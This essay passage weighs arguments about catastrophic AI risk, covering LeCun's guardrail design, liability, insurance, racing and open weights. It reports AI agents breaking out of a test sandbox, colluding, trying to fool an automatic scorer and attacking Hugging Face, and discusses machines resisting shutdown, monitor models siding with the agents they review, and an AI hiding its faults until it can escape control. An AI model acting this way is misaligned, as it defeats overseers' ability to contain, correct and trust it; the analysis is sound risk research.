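Both men accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether designers will think of every action that needs a penalty. A robot penalized heavily for switching off a human might instead lock the kitchen door or hide its own switch. Zador argued that a very powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field round its switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

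LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a single errand but not of an open-ended task such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another participant had raised. He said designers could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, which assumes that the machine lets them. He thought people could also attack a dangerous machine physically, or build a second one solely to neutralize it. He said the specialized machine would always win if it had similar computing resources, but that condition may not hold if the first machine has had time to acquire more.

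Russell's robot example shows that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, but not how often this will happen in practice. Zador fairly pointed out that in the real world, attacking people is risky for a robot because people retaliate. LeCun added that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones.

Bengio thought it reasonable to expect that researchers would eventually work out how to give machines the right values, though he wasn't sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. If failure would kill everyone, a 0.1% chance of it amounts to about eight million expected deaths. People accept far smaller risks only after long argument, so even someone as confident as LeCun would have reason to spend heavily on the problem.

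### A machine with guardrails in its objective

LeCun's answer to Russell is partly a design. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper by LeCun (2022), proposes a machine that would learn how the world works and plan its actions accordingly. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it has six modules. Slides that LeCun (2022) prepared for a physics colloquium that April explain what each of them does:

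- The perception module estimates the present state of the world.
- The world model predicts how that state will change.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls "discomfort".
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.
- The short-term memory stores past states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To plan, the machine starts from the present state, s₀, and simulates taking an action, a₀. The world model predicts the resulting state, s₁ = Pred(s₀, a₀), then the state a second action would lead to, s₂ = Pred(s₁, a₁), and so on. The cost of the whole plan is C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …, and the machine carries out the lowest-cost plan it can find. Because the modules are differentiable, the machine can calculate how a small change in an action would raise or lower the cost and improve the plan accordingly, instead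 of having to try plans at random.

The guardrails go into the cost module. Training cannot change one part of this module, the intrinsic cost, but another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. For a kitchen robot, the task cost might fall as a cup of coffee gets closer to the table, while a guardrail cost rises steeply if the robot's arm moves fast near a person. A plan that involves hitting someone then has a higher total cost than one that involves waiting, so the robot waits.

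This approach has an advantage over current methods. The developers of a language model train it to behave well and then test whether the training worked, but they cannot locate the limits on its behavior inside the model. The coin-collecting agent described earlier learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Under LeCun's proposal, designers would write down the most important goals, and the machine would check every plan against them.

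However, the machine checks the plan only against its own prediction of the world. If the world model fails to predict that a child is behind the door, the guardrail cost stays low and the robot opens the door quickly. A more capable planner searches through more plans, so it is more likely to find an unsafe one that the cost module rates as safe.

Many of the limits that matter are also hard to write down. A sensor can measure how fast an arm is moving, but not whether a machine is misleading its owner. Richard Mallah, another participant in the Facebook thread, said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that people would have strong incentives to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

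LeCun accepts that good objectives are hard to design, but he thinks machines will be much easier to control than people or companies because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He proposes making part of the objective trainable so that the machine's handlers can teach it good behaviour. Bengio agreed that learned values might handle unforeseen cases better than hard rules. But a learned objective can go wrong, as the coin agent's did, so moving any limit from the fixed part to the trainable part gives up some of the protection that made LeCun's design attractive.

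The agents now in use run on language models, so LeCun's guardrails will not restrain them unless the industry adopts his design. This weakens the case as a whole, because if he is wrong about the limits of language models, the first very capable systems will lack the safeguards he has in mind.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is some of the best evidence so far on whether AI systems stay within the limits their designers set. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and its instructions allowed it to do so only through one particular weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs were unintentionally impossible to break into that way.

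OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack and eventually ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. The agents had quickly found a way to work out the hidden data without solving the tasks. In their recorded reasoning, they wrote that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They were wrong, but they tried to fool it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that some agents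 wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computing resources. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the attack. But the agents were not doing what OpenAI had asked. Its instructions prohibited the attack, and METR found that the agents recognized it as out of scope and unethical.

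The most charitable reading of LeCun's remark is that the agents were pursuing the goal their training had given them, a passing score, by any means that worked. This resembles Russell's example of the coffee robot. LeCun's other remark, that OpenAI designed its safeguards horribly, is awkward for his own argument. That argument relies on designers being too sensible to leave out the safeguards, and OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers in the world.

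Nobody gave these agents a drive to dominate, yet they sought information, computer access and influence over their own scorer, as would be expected from instrumental convergence. Self-preservation, the usual example of such a goal, was less evident. Several agents agreed to ruin their own chances on a task so that others could learn from the result. An animal with a survival instinct would be unlikely to do this, so LeCun and Zador seem to be right that AI systems need not have one, though its absence did not make these agents safe.

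METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also redacted some details from the report. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR did not catch any of the copies lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. LeCun's plan to have one AI system police another depends on the policing system being more reliable than these copies were, although he had in mind a machine built for the purpose.

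The attack is weak evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR does not describe any plan to hurt people or hold on to power. Their activity declined after many of the runs ended and Hugging Face cut off their access. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Of the three conditions for loss of control, the attack is most informative about propensity, because it shows that many agents can knowingly break their instructions for a trivial goal.

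### Repairing AI as engineers repaired aircraft

In 2019 LeCun predicted mistakes with AI "as with any new technology", noting that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. According to 박, he also said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.

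This is a good description of how most technology becomes safe. LeCun gives an example from his own field, automatic braking in cars, which he says reduced frontal collisions in Europe by 40% (LeCun 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

In the Facebook thread, LeCun also gave an example from his own employer, which had stopped choosing posts to maximize clicks when it saw the side effects. He considered this an unremarkable correction. Russell took it as proof of his own point, arguing that Facebook's engineers were not stupid and had still given the wrong objective to a system that affects billions of people. The same reply could be made to LeCun's examples from transport, since the engineers who built cars without seat belts were competent but had not yet learned what would go wrong.

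Engineers could learn from past failures because the failures were limited. When a jetliner crashes, investigators examine the wreckage, and the airline can ground its other planes until somebody finds the fault. Fixing a technology step by step requires survivors who still control it. An engineered virus that has spread to every continent cannot be recalled, and loss of control over AI, by definition, means that people cannot regain control. If the first serious failure is of either kind, nobody will be able to apply its lessons.

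LeCun's best reply is that smaller failures will come first and give people time to act. The attack on Hugging Face was such a failure, and developers did respond to it. But an even smaller failure had preceded it. METR reports that agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, and that their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating without permission again, and the attack began three days later.

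OpenAI had a warning and made a repair, but the repair failed. With most products, the company could make a better repair after the next accident. A failed repair matters much more if the damage from that accident could be permanent. In 2019, Bengio worried that as AI systems gain power, each mistake becomes more harmful and leaves less time to react.

The comparison with aircraft also supports more outside control than LeCun has usually wanted. Regulators approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and they can ground it afterwards. Europe requires the braking systems that LeCun praises. He opposes regulating AI research and development, but his position would still allow rules for finished products. Those rules would not have applied to most of the agents in the July attack, because they were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and they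 did the damage during a test.

### Forecasts of zero

Huang complains that predictions of extinction are "not grounded in science," an objection to the quality of the evidence. He also told Axios that overreacting to such fears could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

He has a point, because scientists usually estimate how often something happens by counting past cases, and there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity. An estimate of 10% by 2030 is a judgement, and well-informed people with the same evidence give very different numbers. Coxon's claim that AI developers sincerely expect a disaster is evidence of what they believe, but they could be wrong.

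A forecast of 0% is also a judgement, and the lack of past catastrophes does little to support it. If the chance of a catastrophe were a constant 26% a year, the world would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten years unharmed. By the usual statistical standard, ten years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only annual risks above 26%. Even this overstates what the record can show, because AI systems in 2016 could do far less than those in 2026. The record also could not include a past extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

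Engineers estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, such as a new type of reactor melting down, by breaking it into steps and testing how likely each one is. Researchers can do some of this for AI by measuring whether a system can get round its safeguards, whether it tends to try, and whether the containment holds when it does. The July attack gave worrying results on all three, though only for one set of agents in one badly isolated test.

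Huang could support a low forecast in the same way, by showing that at least one of the necessary steps is very unlikely. Nvidia's claim that its new safety platform could have stopped the attack is a start, because independent testers could run capable agents inside the platform and see whether they escape. Good results would be a reason to worry less about agents that run on the platform, but would not justify a forecast of zero for agents that run elsewhere.

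## The argument that competition and liability make each firm careful

Zuckerberg's reply to Amodei in September 2026 is about companies' incentives, whereas LeCun's case is about what engineers can do. Zuckerberg wrote that people will not adopt agents that ignore their wishes, so a developer that neglects alignment will lose customers. He added that developers face "significant liability" (as quoted by ABC News) if their models cause harm, and that each can slow down on its own. If he is right on all counts, a joint slowdown is unnecessary, because every company already has good reasons to take as long as safety requires.

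Amodei wants to slow the growth of AI's abilities until alignment catches up. Mathur reports that Zuckerberg answered that trust and alignment are themselves "quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that distinguish one product from another. Alexandr Wang backed him at the time. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* quotes Wang making the same point about liability, two months before he himself warned about superintelligence.

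Huang made a similar argument at a Salesforce conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post. He said a company that notices a product is unsafe should stop and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

### Faults that customers notice

Zuckerberg is right about a large class of faults. If an agent deletes the wrong files or books the wrong flight, its owner soon finds out and can try a rival's product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics of accidents and concludes that markets restrain a company fairly well when the people it might hurt are its own customers, because buyers pay less for products they expect to harm them. Where rival products are close substitutes, companies may even compete so hard on safety that they overspend on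 it. This could also happen with AI assistants, which are fairly easy to swap.

Competition encourages care only if customers can tell which companies are safer. In the models Trout reviews, companies tend to take less care when customers know less about how safe a product is. Customers can learn very little about catastrophic risk from experience. Suppose a cautious developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. Over ten years, the cautious developer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the careless one has an 82% chance. Customers would most likely see no catastrophe from either developer, even though one was twenty times as likely to cause one in any given year.

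A capable system might also hide its faults. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI, describes this possibility in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). A system that understood its situation might serve its users faithfully, and so be a popular product, until it had a chance to escape human control.

Customers also have little reason to avoid a model because it might harm somebody else. An agent that helps its user grow a dangerous virus is doing what the user asked, so it is not misaligned in Zuckerberg's sense. Most customers would be horrified to learn that a model could do this, but they would not find out through ordinary use.

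Some accidents happen before a model has any customers. Trout's examples of large accidents that hurt outsiders include a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. He published this seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Customers could not have prevented that attack by refusing to buy the agents, because OpenAI was not selling them.

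Meta's own history casts doubt on the argument. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to young people and had misled consumers about the risks. The settlement does not prove the allegations, but if they are even partly true, a product can keep enormous numbers of users while harming some of them. The month after the settlement, Zuckerberg told NBC News there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". The Express Tribune reports that he wanted developers to concentrate on understanding what users want and handling their information discreetly, rather than on catastrophic scenarios. Customers can judge for themselves how well a company does those two things.

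### What existing law covers

When Huang told CBS News that existing law was enough, he also warned against letting a "doomsday narrative" relieve developers of the laws that already apply to them. His worry has a precedent, since Congress capped what nuclear power plant operators could owe after an accident in 1957. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also recommends a cap for AI developers, but one set well above what they could pay and combined with mandatory insurance. A badly written law could leave developers with less liability than they have now.

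But existing law covers less than Huang suggests. According to Weil, the only clearly available way to sue an AI developer is for negligence, which requires proving that it failed to take reasonable care. Courts interpret this narrowly. When a driver runs somebody over, the court considers whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether his trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would consider whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built the model. Weil thinks a developer that followed standard practice would be unlikely to lose, even if its engineers knew that people could get round the safeguards.

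He wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities that make people liable for the harm that results, however careful they were. In a forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that other legal scholars dispute only minor points of his account of current American law, but that his remedies are much more controversial.

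The laws against unauthorised entry that Huang mentioned are mainly aimed at people who break into computers on purpose. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the laws fit that case poorly.

Legal claims can still be very expensive. Meta's settlement with the states equaled more than a fifth of its 2025 operating profit, and most companies would try to avoid a payment that large. But the risk of such a payment did not prevent whatever conduct led to the claims.

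### The judgment-proof problem

Even under a perfect liability law, a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who can cause more harm than they can pay for have too little financial reason to be careful, because others will bear the rest.

Let p be the chance of a disaster, H the harm it would do and W what the company is worth. Society's expected loss is p × H. The company's expected loss is also p × H if it can pay in full, but only p × W if the harm exceeds its worth.

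Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. That is the cost of a million deaths at $10 million each, a value in the range American regulators use to assess safety rules. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion cannot lose more than its entire value, so its expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. Society should therefore want the developer to buy a $5 billion safeguard that would remove the danger, but a developer that cared only about its own money would refuse.

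The developer would have no reason to pay for some partial safeguards. A measure that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save society $8 billion in expectation but save the developer nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

The $1.5 billion figure is also generous. If the victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the expected loss would fall to $750 million. Executives at the developer who underestimated the danger would expect to lose much less. If they put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, they would expect to lose only $15 million, and if they put it at zero, they would expect to lose nothing. Liability therefore does least to restrain leaders who dismiss catastrophic risk.

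Trout mentions one complication that makes companies more careful. If a company goes bankrupt, victims can't claim the money it has already spent on precautions, so they in effect pay for part of those precautions. But this matters only if a disaster happens, so with a 1-in-1,000 risk, it reduces the effective price of the $5 billion safeguard by at most about $5 million.

Trout cites strong evidence from environmental law that this problem occurs in practice. It includes Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drilling, which found that compulsory insurance can reduce the problem.

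### Size, reputation and insurance

Large companies have more to lose than small ones, which supports Meta's argument. In the same example, a start-up worth $10 billion would expect to lose at most $10 million, 150 times less than the large developer. Writing in 2025, Trout thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay $20 billion in damages, but he thought a bill of that size would probably bankrupt several AI start-ups. California counts $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic, and Meta could pay that many times over if a court held it responsible. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore much stronger for disasters of this size than for an engineered pandemic.

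Reputation also gives firms a reason to be careful, as Huang implied when he tied Nvidia's success to safe products. But a company's value already includes its reputation, so a developer worth $1.5 trillion that lost both its customers and its lawsuits because of one disaster would still lose no more than $1.5 trillion.

An AI accident would also hurt developers that didn't cause it. The public lost trust in the whole nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and an AI accident could have a similar effect. Trout treats this as a collective action problem because a company that causes an accident bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, and so has too little reason to prevent one.

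Executives care about more than money. Few would knowingly accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people to save $5 billion. This reluctance is probably a better reason to trust them than anything in liability law, but it too depends on whether they believe the danger is real.

Insurance could make a developer pay for risk in advance. An insurer that expects to lose $10 billion has to charge at least that much in premiums, and it can offer a discount to a developer that takes precautions. The developer would then have a financial reason to buy a $5 billion safeguard.

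But nobody sells insurance on this scale. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, about a ninth of the damage in the example. Cover for AI is much smaller. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026), the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of another AI insurer said that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

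Anthropic made much the same admission when it applied to sell shares to the public, warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon says in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one developer's error.

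A developer also has little reason to insure itself against damages it could never pay. Trout therefore thinks governments would have to make insurance compulsory, ideally through a specialised insurer that covers the few largest developers. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Compulsory insurance would also be a new outside constraint, which Huang says the industry does not need.

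### Damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to make developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates some of them into taking part, and they suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the system, or one like it, could have caused.

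Whether this works depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, a court could recover the cost of a $10 trillion disaster by charging $10 billion for each near miss, which a company like Meta could pay. If there are only ten, it would have to charge $1 trillion each time. That is two thirds of the value of the developer in the example, and fifty times the most that Trout thinks insurers would cover. Weil accepts that his scheme would probably fail if near misses were that rare. Governments might then have to approve AI models in advance, as they do new drugs.

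*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and that doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that it may be hard to tell which small accidents are signs of a larger danger, and that developers would receive a very indirect signal about what to fix.

The scheme could even encourage a developer to train its agents to avoid the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion of Weil's forum post, a defender of the proposal agrees that this is a danger. He wants courts to award the largest sums for small harms that developers can reduce only by also reducing the risk of catastrophe. That is sensible, but it would be hard for a jury to apply.

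Weil is proposing to change the law, so his scheme cannot support Huang's claim that existing law is sufficient.

### One careless developer among several

Each company may be able to slow down alone, but the public is exposed to the risks from all of them. Suppose five developers each have some chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that nobody causes one is the product of the probabilities that each developer does not. If r₁ to r₅ are the five risks, then:

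total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)(1 − r₅)

In this invented example, four developers each have a risk of 0.1%, and a fifth has a risk of 2%. The fifth developer does not represent any real company. The table shows how the total risk changes when different developers become more careful. Its last column gives the result under a stricter rule, in which the least careful developer alone determines the risk.

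| Change | Total risk | Risk under a strict weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.39% | 2% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 2.20% | 2% |
| The four careful developers eliminate their risk | 2.00% | 2% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 1.40% | 1% |
| The careless developer matches the others | 0.50% | 0.1% |

The careless developer can reduce the total risk more by halving its own risk than the other four can by eliminating theirs. If it doesn't reduce its risk, the total stays at 2% or more, however careful the others are.

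The assumption of independence makes little difference here. Developers use similar methods, so one flaw might affect several at once, but the total risk must be between 2%, the largest single risk, and 2.4%, the sum of all five.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the strict weakest-link rule in 1983. He imagined an island where each citizen builds a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so raising any other wall doesn't help. AI differs somewhat because each developer can cause a catastrophe separately, so the careful developers' efforts still have some value. If they halve their risk, the total risk falls from 2.39% to 2.20%, but this cannot make up for the careless developer's risk.

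This weakens Zuckerberg's conclusion, though it does not fully support Amodei's. A voluntary slowdown by only the four careful developers would remove very little of the danger. The public would gain far more from a minimum standard that applied to all five, which the four careful developers might already meet. But a developer that thinks the risk is imaginary is unlikely to adopt such a standard voluntarily, so someone else would have to impose it.

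A company behind the frontier may add less risk, because its models can do less. A careless developer with a weak model may be safer than a careful one with a model that can break into banks. But if the best models become dangerous this year, a developer a year behind will probably have equally capable ones next year. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

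A developer that publishes its weights can also have a larger effect than its position suggests, because its model's abilities spread to everyone who downloads it. Weil adds that open releases can help other developers catch up, which might push the leaders to rush out new products. He thinks Meta's 2024 release of Llama 3.1 plausibly helped others catch up. If one of the leaders then caused a disaster, the victims could not realistically sue the company that published the open model, even though it had contributed to the risk.

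### Slowing down in a race

Zuckerberg is right that every developer can slow down, but one that does may fall behind its competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

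Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader has an advantage of d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − d, for an expected payoff of about s − d. If the follower stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is at most d/e.

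Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. Competition then limits the leader's safety level to 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.1. If both teams had agreed on a safety level of 0.9, the leader would still have won, but the chance of disaster would have been 10%, and the expected payoffs would have been 0.9 for the leader and 0.45 for the follower.

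Both teams would be much better off with the agreement, including the one that would lose anyway. Neither can achieve this by being careful on its own. The agreement must also be enforceable, because the follower could cheat by cutting its safety to just below 0.8. It would then win the race and raise its expected payoff from 0.45 to almost 0.8.

In the full model, extra teams, greater enmity between them and, more surprisingly, information about each team's skill can each make a disaster more likely. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks than one that has to guess.

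The model is very simple, and Zuckerberg and Huang could reject some of its assumptions. Huang said at the Salesforce conference that choosing between speed and safety was "a false choice", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Zuckerberg's view that alignment is itself a competitive advantage similarly implies that a team in a race will do more safety work if it makes the product better. This is probably true of work that helps an agent follow instructions, but it is less likely to be true of a three-month test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, which delays a release and adds nothing ordinary customers would notice.

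The model also has only one winning team, whereas in most software markets a company can often release a good product months after its rivals and still do well. A delay like the one Meta reports for Muse need not hurt a company much. Amodei said at the same conference that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value of the AI they already had, so they would have plenty to do even if progress stopped.

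A developer that believes superintelligence is near may be much less willing to accept delay. On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI, but that building too slowly was the greater risk for the company. He said that if superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, it would be badly placed for what he expected to be the most important technology in history. He was talking about investment in data centres, and a company can build these quickly while still testing its models thoroughly. But someone who thinks a two-year delay could lose his company its place in that technology will find it hard to wait for safety researchers to finish their work.

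In September 2026, when Wang was still defending the view that liability would keep developers careful, he called racing towards recursive self-improvement "one of the riskiest pathways" to losing control, according to Asianet Newsable. In November he said that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to change course. If he was right, Meta cannot secure a good outcome by slowing down alone.

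## The argument that open weights are safer than concentrated control

Zuckerberg's case for letting each company set its own pace does not explain why Meta should publish a model's weights, which no company can take back later. For that he has a separate argument about power. He made an early version of it in July 2024, in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. The broader version is the essay that Meta published in August 2026. Together they rest on five premises:

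1. The greatest danger from AI is that a few people or institutions, or an AI system itself, will control the most powerful systems.
2. If many people have access to AI of similar power, they will keep one another in check.
3. Publishing weights spreads that access.
4. Outside scrutiny and defenders' use of open models do more good than misuse does harm.
5. If American companies hold back, Chinese open models will take their place.

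Zuckerberg's 2024 essay was largely about software, and compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that overtook companies' closed versions of Unix. He distinguished intentional from unintentional harm, and put scenarios in which AI endangers humanity in the second group. He thought open models should be safer against unintentional harm because anyone can examine them. For intentional harm, he argued that if everyone has similar models, a government has the computing power to run far more copies than a lone criminal can.

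In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg also argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to favour some of them. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are now.

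The example works partly because a court has a judge and fixed rules, and both sides get to reply. Someone who releases a virus does not have to wait for a reply. Whether equal access makes people safer therefore depends on the kind of contest, and in most of Zuckerberg's examples the defence has a good chance.

### Using a model and controlling it

Zuckerberg's argument about power requires people to hold the weights themselves, because an agent that runs on Meta's servers is a poor check on Meta. Yet in the 2026 essay he promises to open only "some" models, and mostly offers access through Meta's own service. He wants to give billions of people a personal agent, with a free version for everyone and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power. Richer people would then have more intelligence working for them, much like the litigant with the only superintelligent lawyer, even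 if an auction may be a sensible way to share scarce machines.

Some supporters of openness object to this dependence on Meta. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, and thinks shared access would help people protect voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted break-ins. But according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), he thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even if they were fully open.

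"Only" is too strong, since a hospital that runs a free model on its own machines clearly benefits too. Lane is right about the dependence, though. The hospital can keep its copy forever, but it cannot afford to train the next version, so it depends on Meta to keep publishing. If everyone uses the same model, they also share its faults.

Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the choice between central control and wide distribution a false one and lists alternatives, including independent audits, liability for harm and regulation of high-risk uses. These could limit what the owner of a powerful model does with it without giving everyone a copy. However, they require a government that people can trust to apply them, and Zuckerberg sees governments as possible tyrants too.

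Zuckerberg's own plan has a similar difficulty. He wants the police and the military to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models, so that criminals are always outmatched. A government with that advantage could also outmatch dissidents. Open weights would still help dissidents, who could use a capable model without asking permission, but the government would keep its advantage. Zuckerberg acknowledges that democracies always face this tension between freedom and security.

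### Releases that nobody can reverse

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, and those who want to exploit the fault have the least reason to switch.

The developer's account checks and its filters on questions and answers also run on its own servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say the central difficulty of open-weight safety is that anyone who downloads a model can modify it however they like. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, but a company cannot do this when people run copies outside its servers. His plan for a private mode, in which even Meta could not read what people share with their agents, would also limit monitoring of Meta's closed service.

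A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw an open model's, so waiting keeps both options available. Suppose an open release would be worth $1 billion to the public in each half-year for two years. Suppose also that the model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous ability that its developer has missed, and that half a year of closed use would reveal it. The ability would cause $100 billion in harm if the weights were already public by then, but no harm if they were still closed, because the developer would withdraw the model.

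Publishing at once has an expected value of 4 − (0.02 × 100), or $2 billion. Waiting six months gives up the first $1 billion but avoids the disaster, so its expected value is 0.98 × 3, or $2.94 billion, even if the closed model is worth nothing to the public in the meantime. If the chance of a missed danger is only 0.5%, publishing at once is worth $3.5 billion and waiting is worth about $2.99 billion. The two options have the same expected value when that chance is about 1%.

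So the permanence of a release does not always justify delaying it. Waiting helps if the danger is likely enough and the developer learns something in the meantime. Ordinary use of a closed model may reveal little about what an attacker could do by retraining it, so the developer would have to try that itself before releasing the weights.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Some safeguards stay in a model when its weights are released. One is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can cheaply undo this, as researchers did with Llama 2. A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

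O'Brien and colleagues tested this method on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They listed suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Another version of the filter used a second program, later in training, to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, including one model without any filter for comparison.

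The researchers then asked the models harmless biology questions related to the knowledge needed for weapons. On the harder version of the test, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They did not seem to have lost any ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers tested whether the protection would last by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not weaken it, but quickly undid the best of the rival methods. This is useful because many people retrain models for innocent reasons and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

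The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they answered well when the researchers supplied the abstract of the relevant paper. Combining the filter with another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it relevant documents.

Resistance for 10,000 steps is weaker protection than it sounds because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text could be the larger obstacle. The dataset and test questions O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly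 dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

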